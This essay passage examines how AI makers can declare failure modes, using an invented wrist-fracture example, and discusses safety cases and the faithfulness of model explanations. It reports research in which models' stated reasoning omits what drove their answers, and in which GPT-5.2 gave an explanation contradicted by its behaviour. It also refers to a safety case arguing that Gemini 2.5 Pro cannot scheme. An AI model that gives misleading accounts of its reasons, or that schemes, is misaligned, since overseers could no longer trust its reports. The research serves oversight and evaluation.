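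A whole safety case also needs to state what would prove it wrong. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument rested partly on the premise that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this premise with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Developers are working on some of the abilities the argument assumes the model lacks, so a case that holds for one model could fail for the next.

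### Rewriting "This system can miss fractures"

The hospital's general warning, "This system can miss fractures", gives a radiologist nothing to check or act on. The version below has four parts. Its clinical details are invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

| Part | Text beside the discharge recommendation |
|---|---|
| Condition | This wrist is in plaster, and the cast covers the scaphoid |
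| Likely error | A break in that bone would not show on this image. Half of the system's discharge recommendations for wrists in plaster are wrong |
| Check | Order a view that shows the scaphoid clear of the cast. If it shows a break, do not discharge |
| Fallback | If nobody can take that view today, treat the wrist as broken and X-ray it again in a week |

The check states what result would reverse the recommendation, so it contains the falsifier. Some evidence suggests that a check matters more than an explanation. Lumbroso cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check, or inconsistencies they could notice, helped them tell the two apart.

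The fallback determines what happens at night or when the scanner is busy, but it is easy to forget. Suppose the new view is available for 12 of the 16 patients in plaster, and the radiologist judges 90% of those 12 wrists correctly with it. Six of the 12 patients have fractures, as do two of the other four.

| What the radiologist does with the 16 wrists in plaster | Missed fractures | Healthy patients kept |
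|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 8 | 0 |
| Decides alone from the original image | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Orders the view for 12, accepts the recommendation for four | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Orders the view for 12, treats four as broken | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The last two rows have the same total number of mistakes. But without the fallback, the radiologist misses slightly more fractures than she would by ignoring the system, because she follows its recommendation whenever the check is unavailable.

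The declaration also needs to state when it should be withdrawn. The maker may retrain the system, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest updating descriptions whenever the model changes. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time with the new view, the hospital could drop the message once the system is right on at least 45 of 50 consecutive wrists in plaster. A system that was right only 80% of the time would pass by luck about one time in 20. Collecting 50 cases would take about six months at two such patients a week, and the hospital would need follow-up scans to know which recommendations were right.

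### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Engineers can write the plaster message from test results, but a language model that recommends an action would usually write its own rationale and falsifier. The strongest objection to relying on them is that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a simple test for the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite doesn't change the answer, the statement was irrelevant to it. The reasoning can also omit what did influence the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models were given hints and mentioned relying on them less than 20% of the time.

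*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of falsifiers. Seven models made simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers then asked each model to change the facts so that it would have given the opposite answer, and gave it the changed facts in a fresh session. On the income task, the changed facts reversed the answer 97% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the rate fell to 36%.

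The 97% overstates how useful the answers are, because models often made extreme changes. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, it answered 46% of the time with the largest house the task allowed. The equivalent for the wrist system would be "I would not have recommended discharge if the bone had been in two pieces." This is true, but it doesn't help a radiologist looking for a hairline crack.

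An extreme falsifier like that could pass Lumbroso's test if the tester tried only the stated condition. The tester should also check whether milder changes reverse the choice. The study's models are now old and newer ones may do better, although its more capable models had no clear advantage.

More recent research gives a better impression of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran something close to Lumbroso's test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models acted as the second readers. They saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar one, with and without the model's explanation. The researchers measured

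share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, it achieves 25% of the possible gain. The explanations of all 18 models helped, by 11% to 37% of the possible gain. But about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every reader who saw one predicted the wrong answer.

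In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

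It is unclear whether models can explain or predict their own behaviour better than other models can. One study found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when it trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. The two studies used different tasks, and larger models might still have an advantage. Training models to write fuller explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

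Lumbroso replies that his test doesn't require honest records, because it compares a prediction from the record with what the model does. It can therefore expose an invented condition, but it can't check one that the record omits. Work by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that such checks are affordable. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, which confirmed that the names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation, with several such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. At that price, it would be practical to test a sample of an AI system's recommendations, though perhaps not every command a coding agent runs.

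### Fields that people fill in as a formality

People may fill in a required field without writing anything useful. Lumbroso designed the field himself, yet when he audited ten falsifiers from his own projects, all ten stated the consequences of a mistake, such as a week's work to switch login systems, and none stated what would reveal the mistake. The hospital's equivalent would be "If this is wrong, the patient may need surgery," which doesn't tell the radiologist which patients to worry about. Ten is a small sample, so as many as a quarter of all his falsifiers could still have been sound.

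The same thing can happen to a whole safety case. Hawkins quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's report on a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The report found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the main dangers and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise. In Haddon-Cave's view, a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins wants engineers to look for challenges to the safety argument at every step as they build it, because people who write a safety case after finishing a design tend to look for evidence that the design is safe.

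More fields are unlikely to solve this by themselves, though Gohar and colleagues hope that better documentation will make audits harder to game. An engineer who treats one field as a formality can do the same with 16. Random checks are a better deterrent. If one in five conditions is there only for show, an auditor who tests ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one. Outside reviewers can look more deeply, but they need much more time. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, which is reasonable for a powerful model but impractical for every line in a hospital's manual.

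### Long lists

Makers who worry about being blamed for an omission tend to declare everything. Hawkins describes safety cases in which engineers included possibly relevant material "just in case", which made the argument about the main risks hard to follow. He proposes separating the argument that the system controls each hazard from the reasons for trusting the evidence, and linking the two. He also separates the claims about operation, so that operators can find the parts that concern them.

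Declarations could work the same way. The radiologist needs the four lines about this wrist, while an auditor needs a link to the test results behind "half", the test date, the software version and the name of whoever approved the wording. If software can detect the condition, the hospital can keep dozens of declarations on file and show only the ones that match the patient. A warning about metal plates would then appear for only one patient in 1,000.

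This solution depends on the detector. If it misses a cast, the radiologist sees no warning and may assume the recommendation is safe. Several declarations can also match the same patient, such as a small child in plaster whose X-ray is dim. The hospital would then have to decide which to show first, and could reasonably order them by how frequent and severe the errors are.

### Who takes the blame

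A declaration can also protect the maker by shifting blame to the overseer. Suppose the radiologist has 30 seconds for each image and no way to order another view at night. The message about plaster appears, she discharges the patient, and the wrist turns out to be broken. The hospital's records show that she received a warning. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

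Disclosure might also make the maker less careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore raised this concern about advisers with a conflict of interest, who may feel freer to give biased advice once they have disclosed it. The effect may not carry over to failure modes, since they aren't conflicts of interest, but a company that has declared its problem with plaster could easily feel less urgency about retraining the system.

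The order of controls for medical devices is a partial answer, because it requires the maker to look for a safer design before relying on information. The check and the fallback also make it easier to see who was responsible. If the declaration specifies another view, a hospital that provides neither the time nor the equipment for it is at fault. In this example, the message would require about two extra views a week, so a hospital adopting the system can work out in advance what it has to provide.

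A hospital can also push its radiologists towards accepting recommendations by asking for reasons only when they reject one. Accepting then becomes the safer choice, whatever the X-ray shows. Lumbroso wants reasons for the recommendation and for the overseer's response to it, including when the overseer agrees. He cites a New Jersey rule requiring judges who decide civil cases without a jury to state their findings and conclusions. The state's highest court reversed one judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded.

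When the reason is recorded also matters. Someone who has to explain a decision after it has gone wrong, to people whose expectations they know, has a strong incentive to write a defence. The radiologist can enter "new view shows the scaphoid intact" in a few seconds before she discharges the patient, and anyone who later questions the decision can compare the note with the image.
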